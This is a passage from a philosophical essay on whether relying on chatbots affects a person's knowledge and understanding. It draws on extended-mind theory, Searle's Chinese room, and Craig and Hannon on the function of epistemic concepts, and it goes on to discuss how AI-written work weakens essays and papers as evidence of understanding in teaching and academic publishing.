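On this view, a person's knowledge can depend on an extended process. Ana could know things through the chatbot once she has learned what it does well and become alert to answers that clash with her other beliefs. This requires more than accepting its answers automatically. The view therefore conflicts much less with critics of AI reliance, because the care they recommend is part of what lets Ana know things through the chatbot.

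Intellectual virtues are different. *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, a 2026 conference talk that draws on Pritchard, argues that AI will become a seamless part of how students think, but that they can't offload the character traits that make up their intellectual virtues. One reason is that carefulness includes deciding when to consult a tool and when to stop believing it. Ana could ask a second chatbot to check the first, but she would then have to decide how far to trust the second. Virtues also include wanting to get things right, and she doesn't acquire that desire by using software that catches her mistakes. A defender of extension could answer that Otto might write "check the date on every entry" on the first page of his notebook. That would help him be careful, but he would still have to follow the instruction when tired and in a hurry.

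Pritchard once hoped that the idea of cognitive extension would reassure teachers. If a tool becomes part of a student's cognitive character, then using it develops that character rather than weakening it. Cassinadri doubts that this helps teachers much with ChatGPT. There is no agreement on the conditions for extension, and teachers would find them hard to recognise in a classroom. Many uses of ChatGPT probably wouldn't meet them. A tool that extends one ability may also weaken another ability or a virtue, so a teacher who knew that a student's thinking was extended would still have to ask whether the tool had weakened anything else.

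He therefore asks how much of the work the person does, regardless of whether the tool is part of her mind, and borrows a classification from the philosopher Marco Fasoli. For a driver, satellite navigation is a substitute if she could find the way herself but just follows the instructions, complementary if she combines it with landmarks and her own memory of the route, and constitutive if she would be lost without it. "Constitutive" here means only that she can't do the task without the tool, not that the tool is part of her mind. A tool can play more than one role in a single request. When a student asks ChatGPT for examples of a concept and then works out which ones fit it, the chatbot is a substitute for thinking up examples and complements the student's understanding of the concept.

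By these definitions the chatbot is constitutive for Ana throughout version D, since she can't answer dependably without it. But this label applies both when she only reads out replies and when she steers the chatbot. To see the difference, we have to divide the task, as Cassinadri recommends. Its parts include choosing what to ask and judging whether the reply answers the friend's question. When Ana only reads out replies, she does almost none of this.

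### The Chinese room turned round

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People push questions in Chinese under the door, and he follows the rules for matching symbols and pushes back answers that any Chinese speaker would accept. He still doesn't understand a word, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. One famous response, the systems reply, is that the whole system, made up of the man, the rulebook and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

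People usually imagine the AI inside Searle's room and themselves outside it. A blog of the Donders Institute, a brain research centre in the Netherlands, raises the question of whether chatbot users are inside the room too, since they write the prompts and act on the answers. Ana certainly seems to be inside it at the passive end of version D, where she copies her friend's questions to the chatbot and passes on answers that she can't assess. She does even less than Searle's man, who carries out all the steps himself.

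We shouldn't credit Ana with understanding on this basis. Her friend could get equally good answers by asking the chatbot directly. So if the pair understands the seasons, as the systems reply tempts us to say, the chatbot understands them without Ana's help. Anyone who thinks a chatbot can't understand anything should therefore conclude that neither Ana nor the pair understands the seasons in this version.

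The case is different if Ana guides the chatbot with her own questions. Suppose it tells her that Earth's orbit is slightly oval. She asks how that fits with a cold January, notices that the reply is about the whole planet while her friend asked about the north, and asks again. Without her, the friend would have received a worse answer, and she couldn't have produced the better one alone, so it makes sense to credit the pair with something that neither contributes separately.

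Crediting the pair is still different from crediting Ana. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the extended mind from distributed cognition, which studies how people and their tools divide mental work. A researcher of distributed cognition could say that Ana and the chatbot solved the problem together without deciding what Ana understands. The extended mind thesis adds that the tool is part of her, just as Clark and Chalmers regard Otto as a combination of a living body and outside resources.

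Searle answered the systems reply by letting the man memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was in his head. He thought the man still wouldn't understand Chinese. Ana in B is in a similar position, with the chatbot's sentences in her head. Defenders of the extended mind can welcome this, since they never thought location mattered.

### What each side has to say about Ana

Someone who accepts extension can say that Ana in D understands why winters are cold, if the chatbot is reliably available and she uses it actively enough to make it part of how she thinks. They then have to accept some odd consequences. If the company replaces the model overnight with a worse one, Ana may understand less in the morning although nothing in her brain has changed, just as Otto's twin has a different belief because of his notebook. If she puts her phone in a locker for an hour, they probably have to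 say that she still understands the seasons while she fails every question about them. Clark and Chalmers say that a brief disconnection doesn't remove Otto's beliefs, any more than sleep removes Inga's.

Clark and Chalmers say the notion of belief *ought* to be used so that Otto believes the address in his notebook, because the wider notion explains more. They don't argue that he believes it in the ordinary sense of the word. People who extend this argument to "understands" should be clear that they are proposing to change the concept. Clark and Chalmers made their proposal about a paper notebook, so generative AI would supply new cases for an existing argument.

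Someone who rejects extension needs a reason why Ana in D falls short, beyond the fact that the chatbot is outside her head. This is easy when Ana is passive, because Hills mainly requires her to use the tilt to work out a new answer, and she never does. It's harder when she steers the chatbot, and rejecting extension doesn't oblige anyone to say that she fails. A violinist needs a violin to play, and we credit her with the ability without supposing that the violin is part of her mind. Ana might similarly have an ability that she can exercise only with a chatbot, and the question would be how much of that ability amounts to understanding the seasons.

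## Explaining, and who counts as a good explainer

Ana's friend receives the same page about the seasons whether Ana forwards it unread (version A) or works through it first (version C), but Ana seems to do more of the explaining in C.

### What makes an explanation good

Philosophers have long debated what makes an explanation good, and Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, note that AI outputs have renewed interest in the question. A good explanation must at least be true and name the real cause. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, imagines a street psychic telling him that his marriage is struggling because his wife has a conflicting star sign. Even if he believed in astrology and felt that this made sense of everything, it would be a bad explanation, because the stars have nothing to do with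 his marriage.

An explanation also has to answer the question that was asked. Chicago and Rome are at almost the same latitude, but Chicago is more than ten degrees Celsius colder in January. If the friend wants to know why Chicago's winters are so much harsher, Ana's page doesn't help, although every sentence in it is true. The tilt affects both cities equally. Chicago is colder because it is deep inside a continent and open to Arctic air, while Rome is near a warm sea.

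An explanation should also suit the listener. A friend who thinks summer comes when Earth is closest to the Sun needs to hear that Earth is closest in January, but someone without that misconception doesn't need this detail.

An AI text can have all of these qualities, because they don't depend on who or what wrote it. It can also seem to have them when it doesn't. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) distinguishes getting an action right from getting the reason right, and warns that a system can do the first while inventing the mechanism. For example, a chatbot might correctly tell you to bleed a noisy radiator, but say the noise came from rust when it came from trapped air.

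Finally, a good explanation holds up to follow-up questions. Ana's page holds up to the January question in the sense that the right answer is consistent with it. But the page can't answer the question, so a person or the chatbot has to, and the chatbot can usually do it faster and better than Ana.

The chatbot can't take responsibility for the explanation. Suppose Ana finds out next week that the page contained a mistake. She ought to tell her friend, who could fairly be annoyed if she didn't. The chatbot has no such duty, for much the same reasons that Sparrow and Flenady give for denying that it testifies. Ana's willingness to take responsibility for the page gives her friend someone to come back to and some reason to think that a person took care over it, though it doesn't make the page any truer.

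In A, Ana can't defend or correct the page; she can only apologise for it. If she adds a note saying that it came from a chatbot and she hasn't read it, she is honestly passing on a document, but nobody has explained anything. If she leaves out the note, her friend will assume that she vouches for the page, though she is in no position to. In C, she can send exactly the same words and be explaining, as a teacher does when she hands out a textbook page that she is ready to discuss.

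The friend may learn just as much in A, since, as Malfatti argued, listeners can come to understand something from a speaker who doesn't understand it. The difference between A and C matters when the page is wrong. Suppose it says that winter days are short because Earth spins faster in December. Ana in C would notice that this would shorten the days in Australia too and cut the sentence, while in A she would forward it. If 5 pages in 100 contain a mistake and Ana in C catches four mistakes out of five, 1 faulty page in 100 reaches her friends instead of 5. On a topic as familiar as the seasons, chatbots make so few mistakes that she would have almost nothing to catch, and her checking will matter less on other topics too as chatbots improve.

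### Craig's question about "knows"

Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), asked why people have the concept of knowledge, whereas most philosophers who study knowledge ask what a person needs in order to have it. Kusch and McKenna (2018) summarise his answer in *The genealogical method in epistemology*. He imagines a small community whose members cooperate, talk face to face and differ in what they can find out. A woman on the ground needs to know whether a tiger is approaching the village, but trees block her view. She needs a way to pick out the right person to ask, and a man at the top of a tree is a good choice. Craig's hypothesis is that we say "knows" to flag good informants like him.

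For Craig, a good informant on some question is typically:

- as likely to be right as the inquirer needs
- honest
- able to make her believe the answer
- available to her here and now
- understandable to her
- recognisable to her as a good informant

These are features of the typical case, and he doesn't insist on all of them every time.

At first, the flag means only "good for me, now". Then people begin to recommend informants to one another. A recommendation has to suit inquirers with different needs, so the flag becomes harder to earn, until it marks someone whom even a very demanding inquirer could rely on in any circumstances. Craig thinks our concept of knowledge has roughly reached this point. He doesn't mean the story as history, because people are still in the woman's position every day.

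Craig's list predates chatbots by decades but is easy to apply to them. A chatbot is available at any hour and easy to understand. People readily believe it, sometimes more than they should, as Steyvers and colleagues found. On common topics it is usually right. The word "honest" fits it awkwardly, because it may have no beliefs to misreport. It does worst on being recognisable, because it can sound as sure of a wrong answer as of a right one.

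Craig also distinguished informants from mere sources of data, such as a wet coat that shows it's raining. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* considers whether LLMs are sources of this kind, like reliable clocks, and suggests that some forms of animal signalling might be a better comparison. People don't say that a clock knows the time, however accurate it is, so being a reliable source isn't enough to count as knowing.

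### Hannon's account of "understands"

Hannon extends Craig's approach to understanding-why and calls the method function-first epistemology. It has three steps.

Hannon begins with a plausible guess, based on facts about human life, about what the concept of understanding does for people. Children start asking "why?" within months of their first words, and adults go on asking. Some explanations help them predict and control things. Others, such as why the dinosaurs died out, have little practical use, and people want them out of curiosity. Nobody can work everything out alone, so Hannon's guess is that we say someone "understands" to identify them as a good explainer.

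Next, he asks what a concept with that function would be like. It would come in degrees, because explanations can be better or worse. It would probably vary with the audience, since a person can be a good explainer in a primary school classroom and a poor one at a meeting of experts. It would also apply only to facts, because nobody can explain why Jesse James robbed a bank if he didn't rob it.

The last step is to compare this concept with how people ordinarily use the word. If the two differ greatly and nothing explains the difference, the guess about the job was wrong.

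In one of Hannon's awkward cases, a presidential candidate memorises a short explanation of climate change for his speeches but has no idea what greenhouse gases are. He can provide an explanation without understanding climate change. Hannon replies that giving one good explanation doesn't make somebody a good explainer. A good explainer can usually tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, elaborate, answer closely related questions, use his own words and say what would have happened if things had been different. The candidate can't do any of this. Ana is in the same position in B, and she falls further short in A, since she couldn't even give the speech.

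Another case is Barney, who saw why there is milk on the floor but can't speak or write. He seems to understand, though he can't explain it to anybody else. Hannon answers that Barney can explain it to himself but can't communicate the explanation, much like a good explainer whom nobody can find. Hannon says something similar about Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island.

Hannon's survey of the field discusses a harder example from Daniel Wilkenfeld. Richard, a brilliant investigator, correctly suspects that failed seals called O-rings destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A cover-up then feeds him so much false evidence that he is only about 30 percent confident in this explanation, although he can still describe in detail how the seals would have caused the explosion. Wilkenfeld says that Richard understands why the shuttle exploded. Hannon doubts it, because Richard, if asked, would give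 the wrong cause or say that he didn't understand. Hannon's doubt fits the idea that we use the word "understand" to find people to ask, since you would learn the truth from Richard only if he were willing to assert it.

Craig's and Hannon's accounts together also help explain version D, though neither discusses a case like it. A friend who can reach Ana only while her phone is working has found a good enough explainer for now. If "understands" has hardened in the way Craig thinks "knows" did, we use it to recommend people to inquirers in all sorts of circumstances, including those where the chatbot is down. That would explain why many people hesitate over D but not over C.

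### The argument from lost function

Someone could build a case for change on Hannon's account. He supplies only the opening claim, and the remaining steps are an extension that neither he nor Craig makes:

1. People have the concept of understanding in order to pick out others who are worth asking for explanations. (Hannon's claim.)
2. For most questions, a chatbot is now better to ask than any person within reach. (Extension.)
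3. A concept that loses its job changes or fades. (Extension, though Hannon and Linda Zagzebski both say things that favour it.)
4. So the concept of understanding will change or fade. (Extension.)

The argument has a gap. According to Hannon, we use the concept of understanding to point out good explainers. It can still do that when the good explainers are machines. Researchers already use the word this way. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues observe that image recognition systems appear to have some understanding of objects and scenes, and language models some understanding of language. If a chatbot passed Hannon's test, we would be applying the word to a new case under the old rule, so its meaning would stay the same. The meaning would also stay the same if we refused to apply the word to chatbots, as we refuse to say that clocks know the time.

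To close the gap, a defender has to say that people no longer need the concept of understanding to find explainers. If everyone takes every question to the same few chatbots, nobody has to work out who understands a subject before asking about it.

### Whether a chatbot is better to ask

For general questions about science, history, law or how machines work, most people are usually better off asking a chatbot than anyone else they can reach. Few people have an expert they can ask, especially late at night, and a chatbot will explain the same point as many times as they need.

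But many of our questions are about each other. Hannon says that questions about why people act as they do are among the most common, and gives the example of why Tom is being such a jerk lately. A chatbot can list reasons why people become irritable, but Tom's sister knows that he is about to lose his job. To find out why there is milk on the floor, you need to ask Barney or someone else who was in the kitchen. For questions like these, the best explainer is usually a person who was there, and people still need a way to say who that is.

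Even where the chatbot is the best thing to ask, somebody may need to check whether it is right. Suppose a town council asks two chatbots why the supports of a bridge are cracking, and they give different causes. The council wants an engineer who can tell which, if either, is correct. Hannon already lists telling correct explanations from incorrect ones among the abilities of a good explainer, so the council can say the engineer "understands" in the old sense of the word.

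A third AI system might do this checking better than the engineer, but the council would still have to decide whether to close the bridge, and people would want to know who decided and on what grounds. Kusch and McKenna report a proposal by the philosopher Michael Williams that connects mature human knowledge with "accountability, due diligence and liability to sanction". He thinks people in a community as simple as Craig's could get the information they needed without a word for knowing, and that they need the word once they have to hold one another to account. If something similar holds for "understands", people will still need that word even when chatbots improve.

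However, being responsible doesn't require understanding. Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot's mistake whether or not anyone at the airline understood how it happened. A council could likewise make a clerk sign for the bridge, but it would lose any chance that the person signing might notice something wrong, which is most of the reason for wanting a signature. People keep looking for someone who understands because they want the person who answers for a decision to be able to assess it.

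Groups have a similar need. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) defines collective understanding partly by whether members can find and combine the relevant expertise, examine disagreements, and continue to do so as evidence or membership changes. A team that takes all its questions to a chatbot still has to know which member to ask when an answer looks odd.

All this suggests that people may say "she understands this" less often to mean "ask her why" and more often to mean "ask her whether this is right". Hannon's account covers both uses. Someone might go further and redesign the concept so that it applies only to good checkers. Hannon's method leaves room for that, since he thinks it can show how well our practices serve our needs and how to improve them. But this would be a recommendation about how to use the word, not evidence that its meaning has already changed.

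### What happens to words that lose their jobs

Some words disappear along with a job. In British industrial towns, workers paid a knocker-up to wake them by tapping on the bedroom window. Alarm clocks ended the trade, and the word fell out of use. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and now it means the machine that replaced them.

For most of history, the word "strong" helped people choose who should carry the grain. Forklifts now lift far more than anyone can, but people still call each other strong by much the same rule as before, and many pay to become stronger even though few of them need to carry heavy loads. "Knocker-up" and "computer" were names for workers, and people stopped using them for human beings when they stopped hiring the workers. "Strong" names an ability that people want for themselves, and "understands" looks more like "strong".

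Hannon makes a point for the other side. He compares the concept of understanding to a hammer, which people can use as a paperweight or a weapon, although its point is to drive nails. He doubts that the concept would serve its other purposes if it didn't serve its main one. That is plausible as a claim about how the concept arose, but less plausible as a claim about whether it will last. Factories would stop making hammers if nobody had any nails, because hammers cost money to make, but people can keep a word without spending any money, as long as they find something to say with it.

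A concept with several jobs may have one main job or several equally important ones. Kusch and McKenna discuss this for "knows", which rival accounts say we use to signal that an inquiry can stop, to assure people, or to honour someone. They compare a beer glass, which is mainly for holding beer and secondarily for looking good, with a Swiss Army knife. The knife's spoon and saw are equally important, and each would be just as useful without the other. They think it plausible that "knows" is like the knife. "Understands" could be too, since teachers use it to decide when to move on to the next topic, and students use it to decide when to stop studying.

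Craig's own account also shows that a concept can gain uses beyond its original one. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken uses the sentence "In 1616, Galileo knew that the Earth orbits around the sun" against the rival account on which "knows" is for assuring people, and Kusch and McKenna point out that it applies equally to Craig's. Everyone can understand the sentence, though nobody says it to recommend Galileo as an informant. Kusch and McKenna add that we shouldn't treat flagging informants as the essence of knowledge just because the concept may have grown out of it, any more than we treat *Homo erectus* as the essence of *Homo sapiens*.

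The best support for the idea that a neglected concept can fade comes from Zagzebski. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that neglect breaks up a concept's meaning, that the confusion seems to justify more neglect, and that "eventually a concept can disappear entirely". She was writing about understanding, which philosophers had ignored for so long that it was hard to say what they had been ignoring. But it was mainly philosophers who neglected it, and everyone else went on using the word. For chatbots to do more damage, ordinary people would have to stop caring whether they and those around them understand things.

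### What understanding does for its owner

Whether they stop caring depends on what understanding does for the person who has it. Hannon's account starts from the needs of the person asking, while the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who wrote about the second-grader and the apes, starts elsewhere. In *Précis of "What's the Point of Knowledge?"* (2021), Hannon says that her writings prompted him to investigate what the concept of understanding is for. She was one of three philosophers who discussed his book in the same issue of the journal *Analysis*.

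Elgin's own work offers a criticism of his answer. According to Penguin's description of her latest book, *Epistemic Ecology* (2025), she sees knowledge and understanding as a stable platform to build on, and people as agents who use what they accept to improve on it. New Books Network adds that, for Elgin, accepting a claim is active and involves reflecting on it and assessing it. She also thinks that relying on other people and thinking for oneself strengthen each other, because individuals learn from a community's standards and then contribute to them. In a paper discussed in Eton College's *Can you teach what you don't know?*, she says that teaching aims mainly to advance understanding and only secondarily to add to what pupils know.

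If she is right, an account based only on who is worth consulting leaves out most of what understanding is good for. Suppose Ana moves to Sydney and looks for a flat in January, when it is hot and every room is bright. Ana in C realises that the winter Sun will be low in the northern sky, so she asks which windows face north. Ana in B has lived in Europe all her life, remembers that south-facing flats are sunny, and takes the wrong flat. The chatbot on her phone would have given her the right advice, but it didn't occur to her that there was anything to ask. An AI system watching through her phone's camera could have offered the advice unprompted. She would then have had a sunny flat, but she still wouldn't have known what to look for in the next one.

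Hannon can accept much of this. He says that people want explanations partly for their own sake, and that a person who understands can explain things to herself. He can also distinguish what makes understanding valuable from what the word "understanding" is for. Strength, for example, was always good for strong people, even if their neighbours first needed the word "strong" to find someone to carry the grain.

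That reply protects his account of what the concept is for, but it weakens the argument from lost function. If understanding is useful to Ana whether or not anyone consults her, she still has a reason to ask herself whether she understands something yet, so that she knows whether to keep working at it.

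## Written work as evidence of understanding

Ana can test her understanding of the seasons by asking herself new questions, but a teacher with a hundred pupils has to rely on what they hand in. For generations that has mostly meant essays, which were good evidence because they were hard to write without understanding the subject. The writer had to decide which facts mattered and explain how one led to another, and a pupil who thought that Earth's distance from the Sun caused winter would eventually write that. Pupils could cheat, but a copied encyclopedia entry seldom fitted the question, and a ghostwriter had to be paid and might tell someone.

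Researchers also took good writing as evidence of understanding. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) describes the academic paper as "proof of work", because reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. He thinks this did no harm while writing well took a lot of effort. In *Writing a paper is no longer a signal*, the computer scientist and journal editor Lemire (2026) recalls that a highly productive professor might finish five solid manuscripts a year. Kostakos says that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle.

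### What a good essay is worth now

Suppose that 60 pupils in a class of 100 understand the seasons. Before chatbots, 90 percent of those who understood wrote a good essay, and so did 15 percent of those who didn't. With chatbots, the figures are 95 percent and 85 percent. The teacher then adds an oral question, which 90 percent of those who understand and 10 percent of the others answer correctly.

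| What the teacher has seen | Pupils who understand | Pupils who don't | Chance that such a pupil understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good essay, before chatbots | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| A good essay, with chatbots | 57 | 34 | 63% |
| A good essay with chatbots, and a right oral answer | about 51 | about 3 | 94% |

Before reading a pupil's essay, the teacher would put the chance that the pupil understands at 60 percent. A good essay used to raise that to 90 percent but now raises it only to 63, so she learns almost nothing from reading it. Good essays are still slightly more common among pupils who understand, so a good essay isn't evidence of ignorance, and a teacher who marks a pupil down because the prose is suspiciously good is making a mistake.

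In the last row, nearly all of the increase in the teacher's confidence that a pupil understands comes from the oral question. A right answer alone, without the essay, would raise it from 60 percent to 93. But one question is hard on nervous pupils, and about 6 of the 57 who understand and wrote good essays get it wrong. If she gives a second question to everyone who gets the first one wrong, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first, nearly all of those 57 pass. A few more pupils who don't understand also pass, so the figure in the last column falls to about 90 percent.

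These numbers are made up, and the 85 percent matters most. In December 2025 the polling firm Savanta asked UK undergraduates whether AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject. About 42 percent agreed, but only 25 percent did in the arts and humanities (Stephenson and Armstrong, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, 2026). These are students' guesses, not examiners' marks. Students also don't have to submit a chatbot's text unchanged. Only 12 percent said they had put AI text directly into assessed work, up from 3 percent in 2024, while far more used AI to explain concepts or structure their thoughts. Some of those students will have understood the subject better as a result, which would raise the 60 percent.

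### Debts that nobody can see

O'Sullivan's question about essays and reports that no longer imply understanding comes from a metaphor in software. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham told his boss that releasing rough code was like going into debt, since it gets a product out sooner but creates more and more work until somebody fixes it. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) applied the idea to machine learning, whose answers he called "as succinct and impenetrable as those of a Magic 8-Ball", except that they seem to be consistently right. In a later chapter, also called *Intellectual Debt*, he grants that this debt can be worth taking on, because people can use an idea before anyone has traced it to its foundations. He thinks the risks are serious partly because society as a whole takes on the debt.

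Ana's debt in version A is much smaller than the one over aspirin, because she could learn the explanation of the seasons from any school textbook in an afternoon. But her case is worse in one respect. Doctors knew they couldn't say how aspirin worked, whereas a teacher with 91 good essays doesn't know which 34 come from pupils who don't understand. All 91 pupils go on to the next course, where their new teacher assumes they know about the tilt.

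The same can happen with O'Sullivan's other example, the analyst's report. Suppose a manager approves a new warehouse based on a forecast. When sales fall short, she asks the analyst which assumption failed, and only then do they both discover that he doesn't know. The forecast may have been as good as any he would have written himself, but the company no longer has someone who can revise it, and it had no reason to suspect this until she asked. The most practical answer to O'Sullivan's question seems to be that the debt was always possible, but written work used to show roughly who had it and how much.

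### Exams, interviews and rules for assignments

Stephenson and Armstrong report that 65 percent of the students in the survey said assessment had changed significantly in response to AI. They recommend that institutions set some assessments without AI and others in which students are expected to use it, and publish clear guidance for each, partly because students worry about being falsely accused of cheating.

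The simplest AI-free assessment is a supervised exam. If pupils write the essay in a hall without their phones, something like the old 90 and 15 percent should return. But exams lack the things that made take-home essays worth setting, such as time to read and rewrite, and some pupils who understand a subject write badly under time pressure.

Oral assessment is the other option. In the New York Times in September 2026, the philosopher Joe Cruz called for courses in which students express ideas in real time, through debate, oral defence or group discussion. He adds that classes must be small enough to make this work (Weinberg, 2026, *Mini-Heap*). Fifteen-minute oral exams for 100 pupils take 25 hours, while a teacher can mark essays at home.

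Doctoral students in many countries already face an oral examination on their dissertation, and this examination may matter more now. Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang studied nearly all US doctoral graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. Weinberg (2026) reports in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* that they found no AI writing before 2023 and some in 29 percent of the dissertations filed in 2026. A candidate can understand her experiments and still have a chatbot write them up, so the figure doesn't show how many of these graduates lack understanding. But it does mean that examiners learn less from the prose.

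Kostakos wants journals to stop judging prose. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of unlimited length that a machine can verify. AI models would check the experimental record, and human reviewers would decide whether the work was worth pursuing. This scheme could produce sound science without anyone finding out whether the authors understand it. Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, does want to know whether authors understand their work and accept responsibility for it, though he thinks that an LLM's involvement is very weak evidence of whether research is good and that counting papers was a poor measure long before LLMs.

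In *Philosophie studieren mit KI* (Handling Ideas, 2026), a German-language guide for students, the philosopher Martin Lenz argues that teachers should give reasons for their AI rules, and that "AI is banned because using it is cheating" isn't one. He thinks a teacher should first say what the course is meant to teach and what activity the assignment is meant to make possible, then ask whether AI helps or hinders that. He cites MIT, which has no single rule for all its courses and recommends that teachers tie their own rules to their learning goals. On this approach, a geography teacher who wants pupils to work out for themselves when winter falls in Australia has a reason to forbid chatbots, while a design teacher who sets a leaflet about the seasons and cares about the layout may have none.

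Lenz is reluctant to see AI write philosophy essays, mainly because he thinks philosophers do much of their thinking while they write. He also reads students' work for signs of what each student was trying to do, including where the attempt fails. He considers the objection that a chat log also records how a text came about, and replies that a log needn't reflect any insight on the student's part. That is right, but a student who wants to deceive him can also ask a chatbot for clumsy early drafts. Lenz's approach gives honest students a good reason to do the work, but teachers who have to certify the results still need supervised exams or oral questioning.

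### The October dispute in philosophy

In October 2026 philosophers began to argue about the same problem in their own profession. Jonathan Weisberg, who teaches at the University of Toronto and co-founded the journal *Ergo*, wrote in a blog post called *Philosophy Fumbles the Bag* that AI needs only a few hours and a little human guidance to produce the kind of paper that makes up 95 percent of what philosophers publish. He was pleased about this, and complained that publishing makes him wait years after he has understood an idea before his dean rewards him for it. If AI destroyed the journals, he thought, philosophers could go on reading, writing and sharing their work, and would lose little besides "a few weak heuristics for assessing CVs quickly".

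In *The Future Currency of Achievement in Human Philosophy*, Weinberg (2026), who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, replied that deans aren't the only people who need to assess philosophers. He lists hiring, promotions, grants, collaborations and deciding whose work to pay attention to as reasons for assessing them. Without several ways of judging, people may fall back on the prestige of a candidate's university. He discusses a proposal by the mathematician Wes Pegden for "deep talks", in which a speaker presents a paper, whoever or whatever wrote it, and commits to reconstructing any detail of the proof on the spot, unaided. Weinberg doubts philosophers would agree that this works for them. A speaker either can or can't supply the steps of a proof, but two philosophers who both understand an argument may disagree about whether an answer to an objection is any good.

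In a commentary also titled *Philosophy Fumbles the Bag*, the Canadian education writer Downes (2026) calls this reply feeble. He thinks whether people have lost something depends on what they valued about the work. Those who wanted to be recognised as deep have, but those who cared about the questions may have gained a good deal. Eric Schliesser, in *When Mind and Phil Review are publishing papers by Claude 7.3*, would also welcome a separation between papers that earn prestige and papers that circulate knowledge. He notes that scholars once earned prestige through calligraphy or fluency in a dead language, which had little to do with advancing knowledge.

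Weisberg and Weinberg's disagreement about journals is over which evidence people need and who needs it. Neither suggests that a philosopher now needs more or less to understand an idea, and Weisberg treats the understanding as complete before the paper goes out.

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) that journals should reject AI-written submissions, because an expert's decision to write a text is evidence that the view in it is worth thinking about. Nobody has time to assess every view on its merits, so readers use that decision as a filter. The filter depends on effort, much as the essay did as evidence of understanding, and it will weaken if experts start to put their names to whatever a chatbot suggests.

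In *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (News For Wombats, 2026), Magnus objects that both Weisberg and Schliesser overlook philosophy's concern with its own history. People read what Descartes wrote to find out what he thought, and Magnus doubts that LLMs keep closely enough to the exact originals. He concludes that a discipline written by and for LLMs wouldn't be philosophy. He allows that the technical problem might have at least a partial solution, and Digital Andy, the chatbot that answers from passages of Clark's own publications, is some evidence that it does. His point about the discipline is harder to answer, because it would still hold if machines quoted perfectly but no person cared what Descartes had meant.

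### Whether the test is all that has changed

The worked example makes it look as if only the test for understanding has changed. The same 60 pupils understand the seasons in every row of the table, and the only thing that changes is how confident the teacher can be that a pupil with a good essay is one of them. If she learned what each pupil could do, she would decide who understands the seasons just as she would have in 1985.

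A philosopher influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein could reply that this separates understanding too neatly from the evidence for it. In the 1930s Wittgenstein distinguished symptoms from criteria. If doctors define a throat disease by the presence of a certain bacillus, then finding the bacillus is a criterion of the disease. An inflamed throat is a symptom, which doctors have learned from experience to expect along with it. Doctors can stop relying on a symptom without changing what they mean by the name of the disease, but replacing the criterion changes the meaning. His *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) discusses a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. Continuing the series correctly, in suitable circumstances, is what people call understanding it, and they don't need to observe an inner state before saying that the pupil understands. Children learn the word from cases like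 this.

The argument about AI would then run as follows:

1. People learn the word "understands" partly from cases in which somebody explains a thing clearly.
2. So a clear explanation is a criterion of understanding and not a mere symptom.
3. If people give up a criterion, they change the concept.
4. Because of AI, people are giving up clear written explanations.
5. So AI is changing the concept of understanding.

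The trouble lies between the second step and the fourth. Children learn from a person explaining something, but teachers have stopped trusting a text that arrives without the person, which was never the same thing. When a boy's sister wrote his essay, nobody who knew said it showed that he understood. Wittgenstein's phrase "in suitable circumstances" already excludes such a boy. The essay looks like a symptom of the boy having explained the subject, and people can stop relying on a symptom without changing the concept.

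Wittgenstein remarks that weighing cheese to fix its price would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. His admirers can use this remark to give a better reply than insisting on the essay. A practice can survive exceptions only if they are few. A teacher could treat 6 misleading essays out of 60 good ones as exceptions, but when 34 out of 91 mislead her, judging understanding by essays has lost most of its point. If live conversation became as unreliable, it would be hard to say what teachers were still doing when they said that a pupil understands.

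A few minutes of questions are still enough, in most cases, to tell whether a pupil understands something. That might change if pupils wore glasses that silently supplied answers. Teachers would then have to say "unaided" each time, a condition that hardly anyone used to mention because most conversations met it. This wouldn't be a new requirement, since a pupil who repeated a classmate's whispers in 1985 didn't count as understanding either. As long as questioning still works, people have kept the same criterion for understanding and lost one convenient sign of it, written work.

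There is some evidence that people change their criteria when AI meets them. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions and interviewed them about AI. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as "genuinely philosophical thinking". They may have realised what they had always meant by the phrase, as someone who meets a good parrot might realise that talking takes more than making the sounds. Or they may have added a requirement to exclude AI. To find out which, researchers would have to show the same scholars work by people, such as a competent but unoriginal student essay from 1990, and see whether they now denied that its author had been thinking philosophically.

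## Competence with and without the tool

Before questioning Ana about the seasons in version D, a teacher has to decide whether she can keep using the chatbot, because that determines whether she passes.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa divides competence into three parts: a skill, the shape the person is in, and the situation. A good driver keeps her skill when she is asleep or drunk, but she is in the wrong shape to use it. On an icy road she may skid even if she is skilled, sober and alert, because the situation is wrong. Sosa thinks a person has complete competence only when all three are right, and that a success is to her credit when it comes from her competence rather than luck.

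Someone who wants to call Ana competent in D can count the chatbot as part of her situation. A driver is no less competent because she needs light to see the road, and Ana might be no less competent because she needs a working phone. But light doesn't enable someone who has never learned to drive to do so. If Ana only reads out the chatbot's replies, someone who knows nothing about the seasons will do as well with it as she does, so the chatbot is supplying the skill. If she steers it, that person will do worse. The difference between them is her skill, and the chatbot is then more like the light.

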